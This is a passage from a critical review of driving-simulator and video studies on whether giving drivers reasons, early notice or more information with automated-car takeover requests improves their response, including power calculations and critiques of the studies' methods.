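Kim and colleagues found that none of the overlays in four studies, including this one, changed how soon drivers first intervened, but all improved some aspect of the driving afterwards. In a study of 46 drivers by Lorenz and colleagues, one overlay coloured the danger area red and another coloured a safe path green. The red overlay, like the sphere, showed drivers where the problem was but not how to avoid it. A quarter of the drivers who saw it braked to a stop without changing lane. None of the drivers with the green overlay did, and they all steered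 similar courses around the obstacle.

Guidance can sometimes speed up the first response too. *Assisting drivers with ambient take-over requests in highly automated driving* (Sadeghian Borojeni, Chuang and colleagues, 2016) tested lights at the edge of the driver's vision. The 21 drivers did a memory task on a tablet until the request came. They reacted sooner and kept a longer time to collision when the lights showed which way to change lanes than when the lights gave no direction, and their workload didn't rise. It made no difference whether the lights moved or stayed still.

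The lights sped up the first response and the arrow on the windscreen didn't, possibly because a driver can notice a light at the edge of her vision while still looking at the tablet, but has to look up to see the arrow. This is a guess, since the tasks also differed. The lights gave an instruction without a reason, so the experiment doesn't show that knowing the reason makes anyone faster.

### What failed, and what the car can no longer do

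One experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Interpretable Information Types on Driver's Situational Awareness* (Fu, Zou and Tan, 2024), did separate the cause of a failure from its consequence. Twenty people aged 22 to 29 rode in an automated car through a simulated city. The car drove itself at 50 km/h for 30 to 60 seconds while they did something else. It then failed to detect the lane lines 100 to 150 metres before an intersection and requested a takeover, which left drivers roughly 7 to 11 seconds before reaching the intersection.

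The request appeared on a tablet that served as the car's central screen. It took four forms:

- "Take over", with no explanation
- *Why*: the reason for the error, such as a sensor fault
- *What*: the result of the error, in terms of what the car could no longer do
- *Why and what* together

Each driver saw all four in random order. A takeover counted as successful if the driver then followed the navigation route on the same screen, which led left, right or straight on.

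Four of the 20 drivers succeeded without an explanation, seven when told which part had failed, 14 when told what the car couldn't do, and 18 when told both. On their face, these results suggest that drivers benefit far more from knowing what the car can't do than from knowing which part has failed. This is plausible, because a driver who learns that a sensor is faulty still has to work out how that affects the car, while one who learns that the car can't see the lanes knows that she has to steer.

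But the success rate is an odd measure, because a driver who ignored the route and chose one of the three directions at random would succeed a third of the time. Four out of 20 is below that rate and seven out of 20 is almost exactly at it, so people who got no explanation or only the why followed the route no better than if they had been guessing, even though it was on the screen in front of them. Perhaps they never looked at it. The route and the explanation shared a screen, so a more interesting message could have raised the success rate simply by keeping drivers' eyes on the screen for longer, when in a real takeover they might need to look elsewhere.

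Drivers also rated their own situation awareness higher on SART when they received an explanation. Compared with no explanation, the score was 3.75 points higher with the why, 5.05 with the what and 5.65 with both. As the opening section explained, receiving an explanation can raise this score by itself, and the researchers didn't check for this by asking drivers factual questions about the scene.

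Fu and colleagues also didn't record takeover time, so their results don't show whether the messages affected how quickly drivers took over. As in the accident experiment, they analyzed repeated takeovers by the same people as if they came from different people. The comparison between why and what is worth repeating with a better outcome measure, because it bears directly on how to word a reason. So far it shows only that the content of a message can change what drivers do next.

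### How many drivers it would take

Null results in this field are as hard to interpret as positive ones. In *Countermeasures to Detect and Combat Inattention While Driving Partially Automated Systems*, Rodriguez Paras and Ferris (2023) tested 24 people on a desktop simulator, with six automation failures each. Drivers did a mental rotation task and counted chickens at the roadside while they supervised the car. Simple cues only alerted them, while complex cues also directed their attention to the controls they had to take over, either the steering or the pedals. Neither the complexity of the cue nor the sense it addressed significantly affected driving, safety, performance on the secondary task or physiological signs of workload.

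This could mean that the extra information was useless, or that 24 people were too few to show a benefit. Drivers seemed to react much faster with any cue than with none. However, the failures without a cue were different events, with boxes on the road in one and a curve in the other, so some of the difference may have come from the events.

A standard calculation shows how large an experiment has to be. Suppose that one group of drivers gets the reason and another doesn't, that takeover times in both have a standard deviation of *σ*, and that the true difference between the averages is *δ*. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level, the number of drivers in each group must be about

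*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²*

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With a standard deviation of one second, the formula gives:

| True difference | Drivers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 16 |
| 0.5 s | 63 |
| 0.3 s | 175 |
| 0.2 s | 393 |

With 15 drivers in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about one second (one standard deviation) or more. Wright's experiment had even smaller groups. The previous section suggested that a short cue could hardly speed up a typical driver's first input by a full second, so an experiment of the usual size will miss most of the effects that there is good reason to expect.

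The spread may be larger than one second. It was 2.1 seconds in the accident experiment, and at that spread, detecting a difference of 0.3 seconds would take about 800 drivers per group.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With a standard error of 0.38 seconds, Zhang, Peng and colleagues needed a measured difference of at least 0.76 seconds for a significant result. If the cue had really saved 0.3 seconds, the experiment would usually have found no significant effect, and any significant benefit it did find would have been at least two and a half times the true one. They measured 0.88 seconds, just above the threshold. A repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller effect, even if the researchers corrected none of its other problems.

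Testing the same drivers with and without the reason takes fewer people, because each driver is compared with herself. If drivers' times in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, about 88 drivers would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 seconds, instead of 350. Eriksson and colleagues used this design and calculate that their 25 drivers gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. They found that first steering inputs didn't change, which is fairly good evidence against a large effect, but they could have missed a saving of a few tenths of a second.

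Similarly, Forster and colleagues found no significant change in how soon drivers switched the automation off, though on average they did so 1.6 seconds sooner with speech. With 16 complete pairs of times and the same assumed correlation of 0.5, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 2.5 seconds or more, so it does not rule out an effect of speech on that final step.

More recent experiments are not much bigger, and many change something besides the reason. *When there is no rush to take over*, for example, tested 32 drivers approaching a motorway exit and compared a single request with one in three stages (information, warning and command). Drivers given the staged request may therefore have been warned earlier as well as given more information. A 2026 experiment with fog and curves focuses on what drivers learn about the system's limits.

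The order effect in Forster's experiment shows the problem with testing the same drivers twice. A driver who has heard "unclear lane ahead" on her first drive will still remember it on a second drive without speech. The solution is to counterbalance the order, use a different hazard on each drive and analyse the first takeover separately. But analysing first takeovers means comparing two separate groups of drivers, and detecting a difference of 0.3 seconds would then take 175 people in each group.

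## Simulator experiments on when to explain and how much to say

An explanation given with a takeover request competes with the takeover itself for the driver's attention. If the car can predict that it will need the driver to take over, it could explain why earlier, when the driver has time to take it in. It could also give a shorter explanation, or only as much detail as the driver asks for. Researchers have tested all three approaches in driving simulators, but the results are hard to interpret because an early explanation also gives the driver more warning.

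### Explaining the car's own braking

Most papers on this question cite an experiment that involved no takeovers. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a simulated car for about half an hour. They steered and used the pedals themselves, but the car braked automatically if debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a fourth heard nothing.

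Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Hearing only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", made no difference compared with silence. Koo and colleagues concluded that drivers need both messages when safety is at stake.

The evidence for this is weak. The researchers compared six measures of safe driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed significantly. Its F value implies a p-value of about .011, which would miss the threshold of about .008 under a standard correction for six measures. The researchers also report that the combined message made drivers anxious. But they say higher scores on their index of feelings are more positive, and drivers given the combined message scored 15.57, against 11.75 for those they describe as feeling best,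 so one of these statements must be wrong.

This was the reverse of a takeover, because the car briefly took control from a driver who was already watching the road. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) compared explanations given seven seconds before the car acted with explanations given up to a second afterwards, but its drivers never had to take over either.

### Fifteen more seconds or a reason

Of these experiments, *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to separating time from content. Its 23 drivers, all in their twenties, played the puzzle game *2048* on a tablet while the car drove itself through a city towards roadworks. On the way, another road user behaved dangerously, for example by swerving between lanes or carrying an unsecured load. The takeover request was always a beep 15 seconds before the roadworks, and drivers confirmed the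 takeover by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

The researchers varied what drivers heard besides the beep. In the plain notice, a voice told drivers to watch the road and expect a handover request in 15 seconds. The explanation for the swerving car described its three recent lane changes, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and ended with the instruction to take over before the roadworks. Each driver experienced all four versions in a balanced order and then ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Drivers also used a 20-point scale to rate how much time pressure they felt.

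| Version | 30 s before the roadworks | 15 s before the roadworks | Average rank | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Late explanation | Nothing | Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Notice only | Notice | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Early explanation | Notice with explanation | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

The early explanation had the best average rank, and 13 of the 23 drivers ranked it first. Most of its advantage over the beep came from the extra time. Fifteen seconds' notice improved the average rank by 1.74 places without an explanation and by 1.13 places with one. Adding an explanation improved the average rank by 0.78 places without the notice and by 0.17 places with it. Neither gain from the explanation was significant after Wiehr and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

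The explanation may still have helped drivers who already had the notice. The standard error of each difference was 0.38 places, so the true gain could be most of a place. The researchers had planned to test 48 people, but the pandemic closed the university before they could.

The ratings of time pressure are less favourable to explaining. Drivers felt least hurried with the notice alone, which they rated at less than half the pressure of any other version, though Wiehr and colleagues emphasise that drivers felt most hurried with the beep alone. Adding the explanation to the notice brought the pressure back almost to the level of the late explanation, even though drivers had just as much warning. The likely cause is the length of the explanation, which has 35 words in English translation and would take about 14 of the 15 seconds before the beep. Eight drivers complained that this version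 took too long or gave too much information. The researchers report no direct test of this difference in ratings, and their overall test treated the 92 ratings as if they came from 92 people, so the difference is only a lead to follow up.

The late explanation had a worse problem, because it began just after the beep and ended with the instruction to take over, when the car had nearly reached the roadworks. One driver said they had understood the beep, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me". Two drivers called this version the most complicated, but two others said it helped them focus.

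The published results come from questionnaires, rankings and interviews. They include no takeover times or driving measures, so they don't show how well drivers took over. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, and time pressure was the only workload rating that did. Wiehr and colleagues cite a study in which a sound before the takeover request made drivers look at the road more and leave their secondary task earlier, which is some behavioural evidence that advance notice is useful even without an explanation.

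To give an explanation 30 seconds ahead, the car must also detect the problem 30 seconds ahead, which is 417 metres at 50 km/h. A map can show roadworks at that distance, but Wiehr and colleagues admit that predicting so early that a nearby driver will run a red light is unrealistic. The car can therefore give the version that drivers liked best for planned or slowly developing limits, but not in many of the most dangerous emergencies.

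### A text before a three-second alert

Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, timed the takeovers and found a benefit. Their 54 participants, mostly students with about two years' driving experience, searched for numbers in a grid while the car drove itself through a simulated city. Lights inside the car showed how uncertain the system was, from green through yellow to red. The lights were steady for some drivers and flashed or slowly pulsed for others. When the lights turned red, about half the drivers also saw text giving the cause.

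In one event, the car entered fog and the lights turned yellow. As the fog thickened, the lights turned red, the car slowed further, and drivers in the explanation group read "Dense fog area, visibility too low". The system requested a takeover only when it detected a stopped vehicle 33 metres ahead, giving drivers three seconds to respond. That is barely longer than the average takeover time across studies, so a driver who was still looking at the grid had almost no time to spare.

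Drivers with the text reacted faster after the request (p = .007) and kept a longer minimum time to collision (p = .007), but did not brake significantly harder. Their position in the lane varied more (p = .047), which Huang and colleagues interpret as less stable driving. That may be too harsh, because a driver who leaves a wider gap when steering round a stopped vehicle will also vary her lane position more. Drivers with the text also rated the automated car as less acceptable and less useful, perhaps because they already knew from the lights that something was wrong.

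So an explanation can go with a faster and apparently safer takeover. But did it help because it explained anything?

The explanatory text appeared before the takeover request, in the middle of the display above the driving controls. Drivers without the text also got some warning at that moment, but only from red lights designed for peripheral vision. The text was a second, more conspicuous signal, so it could have prepared drivers even if it had only read "Be ready". Some drivers in the explanation group took over before the request, as one would expect if they had understood the text as a warning.

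The content of the message also suggests a warning effect. The text named the fog but not the stopped vehicle that was the danger, so it couldn't have told drivers where the vehicle was or which side to pass it on. It might still have helped them expect something hidden in the fog, which would be an effect of content. The physiological measures are inconclusive. Drivers with the text had larger skin conductance responses, a sign of arousal, but they did not spend a significantly larger share of the time looking at the road while the lights were red.

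The analysis makes the result look more certain than it is. With 54 people in six groups, a comparison between people has 48 residual degrees of freedom. The published tests of takeover performance have 78, which implies the researchers analysed 84 takeovers as if each came from a different person. Because each driver saw the text either on every relevant occasion or never, this mistake usually makes the p-values too small. If each driver's two takeovers had a correlation of 0.5, the correct F values could be as low as two thirds of the published ones. The gains in reaction time and time to collision would then still be significant, at about p = .03, but the difference in lane position would not, at about p = .10.

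Fifty-four drivers with two takeovers each should produce 108 takeovers, but 24 are missing and the paper doesn't explain why. Some may belong to drivers who took over early and therefore had no ordinary reaction time. Dropping these takeovers from the average would exclude the drivers who got the most from the text, while counting them as zero would make the other drivers look faster than they were.

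### Longer messages and later steering

If drivers get a warning anyway, designers still have to choose how much to tell them. *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* (Wang, 2024), a Virginia Tech dissertation, compared three voice assistants in a moving simulator with 39 drivers. For the same kind of situation, one assistant named what was there ("Static obstacles in your lane ahead"), another predicted what would happen ("Your lane will be blocked in 600 feet"), and the third did both.

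Takeover times in the experiment were nearly identical, at 7.39 seconds with the fuller assistant and 7.35 and 7.44 seconds with the two shorter ones. Wang varied the amount of information only while the person was driving manually, so these times don't show whether it affects takeovers. During manual driving, the messages came eight seconds before a hazard, and Wang measured response times from when the voice started. The word counts below are for the example just given, and the response times are averages over several hazards.

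| Message | Words | First steering | First braking | Drivers who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and forecast | 14 | 6.15 s | 5.18 s | 21 |
| Obstacle only | 6 | 4.89 s | 4.93 s | 14 |
| Forecast only | 8 | 4.67 s | 4.39 s | 4 |

Drivers liked the longest message best but steered latest with it. They started to steer 1.48 seconds later than with the forecast alone, which left 1.9 seconds before the hazard instead of 3.3.

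The obvious explanation is that the drivers were still listening to the message. At a normal speaking rate, its 14 words take 5.6 seconds, so the average driver steered about half a second after it ended. Wang doubts that length was responsible, because braking times didn't differ significantly. But braking was also slowest with the longest message, 0.8 seconds slower than with the forecast alone. With only 31 drivers in that comparison, the lack of a significant difference is no reason to reject message length as the cause.

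The dissertation's printed p-values for the overall tests are about a third of what they should be, given the F values, apparently because of a misapplied adjustment for multiple comparisons. For steering, the dissertation prints .006, but the F value gives .017, which is weaker evidence of an effect but still significant at the usual .05 level.

Faster steering was not clearly better. Drivers said the forecast alone surprised and confused them, and they searched the road for whatever was going to block their lane. Their speed also changed more abruptly than with the message that named the obstacle. Nobody crashed with any of the assistants. "Static obstacles in your lane ahead" may be the best of the three messages. It is the closest to a cause cue, and drivers responded to it almost as quickly as to the forecast and liked it much more.

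These drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, so they could already see many of the hazards. A driver who has just looked up from a magazine may need more information, but she also has more to do while she listens.

### Letting the driver ask

An assistant could avoid long messages by giving the reason only on request. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested this with 30 drivers and two small humanoid robots, which sat beside the driver and spoke for the car. On the first drive, the robot said what was happening or what to do, such as "please take over", and then explained why. On the second drive, a different robot left out the reason, but drivers could say "more information" up to twice at each event.

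Takeover time did not differ between the two robots (p = .91). Taylor and colleagues timed takeovers from the moment the robot finished saying "please take over", and drivers typically switched the automation off about two seconds later. The reason came after the command, so most drivers would have been acting before they had heard much of it. A reason given that late can hardly speed up the takeover, and it apparently didn't slow it either. This fits the earlier timing argument and suggests that a car that explains itself should ask for the takeover first.

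The null result is weaker than it looks, though, because everyone got the full explanation on the first drive. The researchers chose this order so that drivers would know what they could ask for. But if the explanation made drivers half a second faster on the first drive and practice made them half a second faster on the second, the two drives would have come out equal.

Nine of the 30 drivers never asked the on-demand robot for an explanation, and only three asked at more than four events, so it mostly didn't explain. Even so, 18 drivers preferred the robot that told them everything at once. Some said that asking for information during a takeover could be dangerous, while others found the full explanation distracting.

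*The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents* (2022) reports a very similar experiment with 25 drivers, in the same fixed order. The researchers measured takeover time from the start of the robot's command rather than the end, and the times again did not differ significantly. This time 84% of drivers preferred to hear everything at once. The researchers also paused the simulation and asked factual questions about the scene. Drivers whose robot gave accurate information perceived more of their surroundings than drivers whose robot was sometimes wrong, but the paper reports no such benefit when the robot gave the reason unprompted.

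Accuracy also affected takeover time, but two experiments found opposite effects. In Taylor's experiment, drivers took 2.45 seconds to take over when a third of the information was wrong and 1.54 seconds when all of it was right. In a later experiment from the same university, drivers took longer to take over with the accurate assistant. The thesis describing that later experiment, *The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance* (2023), compared three amounts of information among 53 recruits. *When more is less* appears to report the same experiment with 48.

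In that experiment, the middle amount of information worked best. According to Wang, this meant saying what the car was doing and why, without forecasting what would happen next. Drivers who heard this had better situation awareness and a lower workload than the others, but only when the assistant was accurate. This result seems to conflict with the suggestion by Chen's group that an operator who is short of time can do without the reason, but it doesn't refute the suggestion, because no group heard the action and the forecast without the reason. The amount of information also affected takeover time and lane keeping, so telling drivers as much as possible is no safer as a rule than telling them nothing.

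### Spreading the request over several stages

Some takeovers are predictable, such as when a car that can drive itself only on a motorway approaches its exit. *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* (2023) notes that other researchers have recommended warning drivers up to 60 seconds ahead in such cases, but that such an early warning makes it hard for drivers to judge how urgent the takeover is. A driver warned that early may go back to reading and then have to rush.

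In one simulator experiment, 32 drivers each made 12 takeovers at motorway exits. The staged takeover requests had three steps (information, warning and command) and used speech, moving images or both. Drivers who received a staged request spent less time preparing to take over and were less likely to keep switching their attention between the road and what they had been doing.

*When there is no rush to take over*, which seems to analyse the same experiment, adds that these drivers looked at the road and took over sooner, were better prepared mentally, and reported more trust and less workload. The gains were largest for women and for drivers who waited for the command before starting to take over. Those who waited apparently used the earlier stages to prepare.

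This result supports staged requests, but it provides little evidence on whether giving reasons helps. Every takeover was for the exit, and drivers knew that. The stages gave them a sense of how much time was left, and several signals instead of one. Three chimes of increasing urgency might have worked as well. An experiment on explanations would need to include such chimes for comparison, because otherwise the benefit of reminding the driver three times could be mistaken for a benefit of naming the cause.

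### Do new drivers need more?

The right amount of information may depend on the driver's experience. In *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design*, Xie and Yuan (2024) compared ten drivers with less than five years' experience with ten who had more. The simulated car drove itself for five minutes, then prompted the driver to take over less than six seconds before it would have crashed at motorway roadworks. The dashboard showed one of three sets of information. The basic set covered the traffic, the route and the state of the system. The next added an explanation of the system's behaviour and an analysis of the hazard, and the fullest added predictions and a recommended action.

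| Information on the dashboard | Successful takeovers | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60% | 5.02 s |
| Basic and explanation | 80% | 4.48 s |
| Basic, explanation, and predictions with advice | 90% | 4.21 s |

Xie and Yuan conclude that experienced drivers need only the first two kinds of information, while new drivers also benefit from predictions and advice. This is plausible, since someone who has driven past hundreds of roadworks presumably doesn't need to be told to change lanes.

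Their data can't support that conclusion, however. The researchers presented the three sets "in turn" and don't report varying the order. If everyone started with the basic set, the improvement could come from practice alone. Reaction time fell by 0.54 seconds from the first set to the second and by 0.27 seconds from the second to the third, and shrinking gains are typical of practice. The paper also gives no significance tests, and with ten people in each group, one person changes a group's success rate by ten percentage points.

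The fullest set also has the familiar confound. Its predictions included whether a takeover was imminent, so it warned drivers before the request and then told them what to do. The warning or the instruction could have helped even if the explanation did not. The researchers also paused the simulation before, during and after each takeover to ask drivers about the situation. A pause during a six-second emergency gives drivers thinking time they would not have on a real road.

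### The control group that is missing

An experiment could separate the effect of the content from that of the extra time by giving one group an equally early message with no reason in it. Wiehr's notice was similar, but it was much shorter than the explanation and included exactly when the request would come. A cleaner comparison would match the messages in everything but the cause. In the following design, which uses fog again, both early messages have six words and both requests have four.

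| Group | 15 s before the request | At the request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Nothing | Chime, "Take over now, please" |
| Late cause | Nothing | Chime, "Take over now: fog" |
| Early notice | Chime, "Please get ready to drive soon" | Chime, "Take over now, please" |
| Early cause | Chime, "Thick fog, get ready to drive" | Chime, "Take over now, please" |

Everything else would be the same for all four groups. If *P*, *N* and *C* are the average takeover times with the plain request, the early notice and the early cause, then

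*P − C = (P − N) + (N − C)*

The left side is the total time saved by giving the cause early instead of making a plain request. The first bracket on the right is the benefit of being ready sooner, and the second is the benefit of knowing the cause. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers take an average of 2.7 seconds to respond to a plain request, 2.0 seconds with early notice but no cause, and 1.9 seconds when they are also told the cause early. Giving the cause early then saves 0.8 seconds over the plain request, but 0.7 of those seconds come from the warning. Without the notice group, an experimenter would attribute all 0.8 seconds to the explanation.

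The late-cause group instead shows whether the cause helps when there is no extra time. A full explanation of the reason would need to be tested against an early notice of the same length, because a five-second spoken message may hold a driver's attention longer than a two-second one.

Early messages also require response times to be measured differently, because drivers can take over before the request. These drivers should stay in the analysis, and the simplest way to include them is to record how many seconds remain before the hazard when they first steer or brake. If the request comes seven seconds before the hazard, a driver who reacts two seconds after the request has five seconds left, and one who acts two seconds before it has nine. This measure also prevents a message from seeming effective only because timing started after the message ended.

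The difference between the early notice and the early cause will probably be small, so the experiment has to be large. Detecting the 0.1 seconds in the invented example would take almost 1,600 drivers in each group, by the formula in the previous section and with a standard deviation of one second. A more practical experiment would look for the effect where a cause ought to matter most. A neutral notice can make a driver look up, but it doesn't identify which of several visible problems the car can't handle. An experimenter could therefore put worn lane markings just before roadworks, make either one the trigger, and record whether drivers slow down, change lanes or hold their course.

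## Reaction tasks, video clips and online studies

Researchers can collect far more responses with video clips and key presses than with a driving simulator. One person at a computer can respond to hundreds of short driving clips in under two hours, and researchers can show a single clip to hundreds of people online. But participants in these studies don't take over a car. Their key presses show when they responded and what they chose, not whether they would have changed lanes safely.

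### A saving of 40 milliseconds

*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from research on task cueing, in which psychologists tell people which of two tasks is coming and measure how much the information helps. The analysis covered 45 licensed drivers with an average age of 23.

In each trial, the participant watched a video of a car driving itself along an empty four-lane road. After two to seven seconds, a cue appeared for 0.75 seconds. An informative cue showed whether she would have to change lane or change speed. An uninformative cue showed only that one of the two was coming. A sign then gave the new lane or speed. She pressed the left button to move left or slow down, or the right button to move right or speed up. Each participant completed 192 trials that counted.

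Both cues came at the same moment and lasted equally long, so the comparison separates the effect of a cue's information from its effect as a warning. Few of the simulator experiments separated these effects.

People responded about 40 milliseconds faster on average after an informative cue than after an uninformative one (585 and 628 milliseconds). The test statistic implies a standard error of about 5 milliseconds, compared with 380 in the simulator experiment on "An accident ahead". Error rates did not differ significantly (0.8% and 0.9%), but they were so low that there was little room for improvement.

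In half the trials, an interruption between the cue and the sign required the participant to decide whether a string of letters was a real German word. This task stood in for distractions such as a phone call. The informative cue saved 50 milliseconds without the interruption and 37 after it. Berger and colleagues conclude that informative cues are worthwhile even when something interrupts the driver.

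However, people took longer to judge the interrupting word after an informative cue (787 milliseconds) than after an uninformative one (756), perhaps because it was harder to turn to the word when they had already prepared for a specific driving task. This 31-millisecond delay offset most of the 37 milliseconds they saved on the driving response. The net gain from cue to final response was about 6 milliseconds, though a driver who ignores her phone would avoid the delay.

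The benefit of the informative cue was largest at the start of the experiment and shrank with practice, though it never disappeared. Real drivers get little practice at takeovers, so the average benefit may understate how much a cue would help them. But participants completed several practice blocks before the first trial that counted, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to their first takeover request.

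The cue also named the type of action, as "change lane" does, rather than the cause of a failure, as "thick fog" does. A cause cue could be less useful than the one in this experiment, because a driver who hears "thick fog" still has to work out that she should slow down. It could also be more useful, because it might help her find the hazard. Berger's participants had nothing to find, since a sign in the middle of the screen showed them exactly what to do.

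Forty milliseconds is tiny compared with a takeover time of two or three seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels little more than a metre in 40 milliseconds. If a cue shortened a real takeover by the same proportion as these key presses, about 7%, it would save roughly 0.2 seconds, too little for most simulator experiments to detect. We have no strong reason to expect the same proportion, because much of a real takeover consists of steps that weren't part of this experiment, such as putting down a magazine and checking a mirror. The experiment is good evidence that people can use the content of a cue to prepare, but it tells us little about how much time this would save on a road.

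### "Roadwork ahead"

In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) instead showed many people one takeover each. The 225 participants watched an online video of an automated car on a two-lane highway. After 50 seconds the car approached roadworks and requested a takeover, and the video ended 11 seconds later.

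The researchers divided people into nine groups. One saw the drive without any request. The other eight covered four levels of information, each given either mainly on displays or with a spoken message as well. The lowest level was a bare request with a countdown. The second added the reason, "Roadwork ahead". The third gave data such as the distance, the speed limit and the position of other vehicles, and the fourth also highlighted objects on the road.

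To test situation awareness, the researchers asked four factual questions after the video:

- How many people were at the roadworks?
- What was the speed limit there?
- Had the car overtaken a truck?
- What colour was the vehicle in front?

The table gives the average number of correct answers out of four.

| Information | Display only | Display and speech |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 1.72 | – |
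| Bare request | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Request and reason | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Data | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| Data and highlighted objects | 1.72 | 1.84 |

The second and third rows compare a bare alert with a cause cue. Adding the reason raised the average by 0.04 correct answers, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so it had no large effect on what people could recall. Cause cues could still be useful, because people here could see the roadworks for themselves, and being told about them wouldn't help anyone remember details such as the colour of a car.

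The groups that got data seem to have been more aware, but the display had shown them one of the answers, the speed limit. With the display alone, 16 of the 25 people who got data knew the speed limit, compared with two of the 25 who got only the request and the reason. That difference of 0.56 correct answers per person accounts for the entire gap between 1.72 and 1.16, and the two groups did equally well on the other three questions. Knowing the speed limit is useful, but the people who got data had apparently learned it from the display without noticing more of the road.

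The test was also crude. Someone who guessed whether the car had overtaken a truck and which of five colours the vehicle in front was would get 0.7 of these two answers right on average. Only 16% of people knew how many workers they had seen.

People's ratings of their own awareness did not match their test scores. The group without a request and the group that saw data and highlighted objects without speech both averaged 1.72 correct answers. On the SART questionnaire, however, the second group rated its awareness significantly higher, averaging 22.48 compared with 16.04.

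The request also changed what people believed about the car's abilities. When asked whether the car had recognised road signs in time, people who saw no request gave an average rating of 2.92 out of 5, while those who saw a bare request gave 4.08. The bare request contained no information about road signs. People seem to have concluded that a car that warned them must also detect its surroundings well.

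Colley and colleagues conclude that a car needs only to tell people that they must take over. That conclusion is too strong for Level 3, because they asked all participants to follow the whole journey attentively. Even those who received no takeover request were presumably watching the road. A driver who has been reading has more to catch up on and might benefit from information that was redundant for these participants.

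### When the explanation contains the answer

The online experiment by Avetisyan and colleagues seems to show that explanations do improve scores on tests of situation awareness. The 340 participants watched six clips, each 30 to 45 seconds long, in which an automated car did something puzzling. In one, the car stopped abruptly, and a pedestrian then crossed from behind a bus.

A control group got no explanation. The other participants got one of three explanations, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, as text or as text and speech. The perception explanation was "Running pedestrian detected". The comprehension explanation added that the pedestrian intended to cross the street, and the projection explanation also gave a 90% risk of hitting the pedestrian. Each clip froze partway through for three multiple-choice questions, one per level, and the maximum score across all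 clips was 18.

All three kinds of explanation raised scores well above the control group's, and the type of explanation, including none, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. But people could have found some of the answers in the explanations. The researchers published sample questions from a training clip that also involved a pedestrian. For one about what had caught the viewer's attention, the correct answer was "Pedestrian's intention to cross the street", almost the same words as the explanation in the bus clip. If the real questions resembled the samples, participants could have scored well by repeating what they had just read.

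One result suggests that people were not only copying answers from the explanations. The shortest explanation mentioned only what the car had detected, yet people who got it did not score significantly worse than those who got the longer ones, which contained more of the answers. If people had only been copying, the longer explanations should have helped more. Perhaps people who read "Running pedestrian detected" could work out the rest. That would favour a short cue, but these people had no secondary task and were not about to drive.

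The comprehension explanation produced the most trust but also raised workload. The three explanations did not differ significantly in tested awareness, so there is no sign that the extra trust came from knowing the scene better. A designer who chose the most trusted explanation would increase drivers' workload without any measured gain in awareness.

The satisfaction ratings showed a different pattern again. With text-only explanations, people were less satisfied with the longest than with the two shorter ones, but adding speech made the longest more satisfying. Which explanation is best therefore depends on which questionnaire is used to judge it.

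### Six people for each result

*Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* reports reaction times and situation awareness. Eighteen young drivers watched eight-second dashcam clips, each with one of three head-up displays added, and pressed a key or clicked a mouse to take over. The researchers timed reactions from the first visible sign of the hazard, not from a takeover request. They then froze the clip to test awareness. The table averages the published results for men and women across three hazards.

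| Display | Reaction time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple drawing of the lanes and the car | 0.81 s | 67% |
| Moving model of the surrounding traffic | 1.28 s | 46% |
| Graphics laid over the real road | 0.75 s | 86% |

The moving model showed far more of the traffic than the simple drawing, but people using it responded later and answered fewer questions correctly. They may have been watching the model instead of the road. Graphics laid over the road avoid that problem because the driver can look at both at once.

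These lessons for designers are plausible, but they are based on very small samples. Only six people, three men and three women, saw each combination of display and hazard. The analysis also treated the 54 responses as if they came from 54 people, when 18 participants gave three each.

The researchers conclude that graphics on the road help most in complex scenes. This conclusion depends on comparing different groups of six people, with only one hazard at each level of complexity, so a few slow participants or one unusual clip could have produced the pattern. The experiment tested ways of showing traffic, and none of the displays gave a reason for taking over, so it provides no evidence on whether explaining a request helps.

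### Knowing the scene and making the right choice

Even a good test of awareness doesn't show whether the driver would do the right thing. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, tested both awareness and decisions. They showed 32 people animated clips, one to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane highway. In some clips, a stationary car blocked the lane ahead. After each clip, participants chose whether to steer left, steer right, only brake or leave the automation on. They then rebuilt the scene from memory by placing cars on a view from above. Because participants couldn't affect the video, they all judged the same scenes, whereas in a simulator the scene changes depending on whether the driver brakes.

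The correlations between awareness and correct decisions were low to moderate. This makes sense, because a driver who wants to steer left needs to know that the left lane is free, but not how fast a distant car on the right is going. Drivers can also understand the problem and still choose badly, as some people did in the drone experiment by Gundappa and colleagues.

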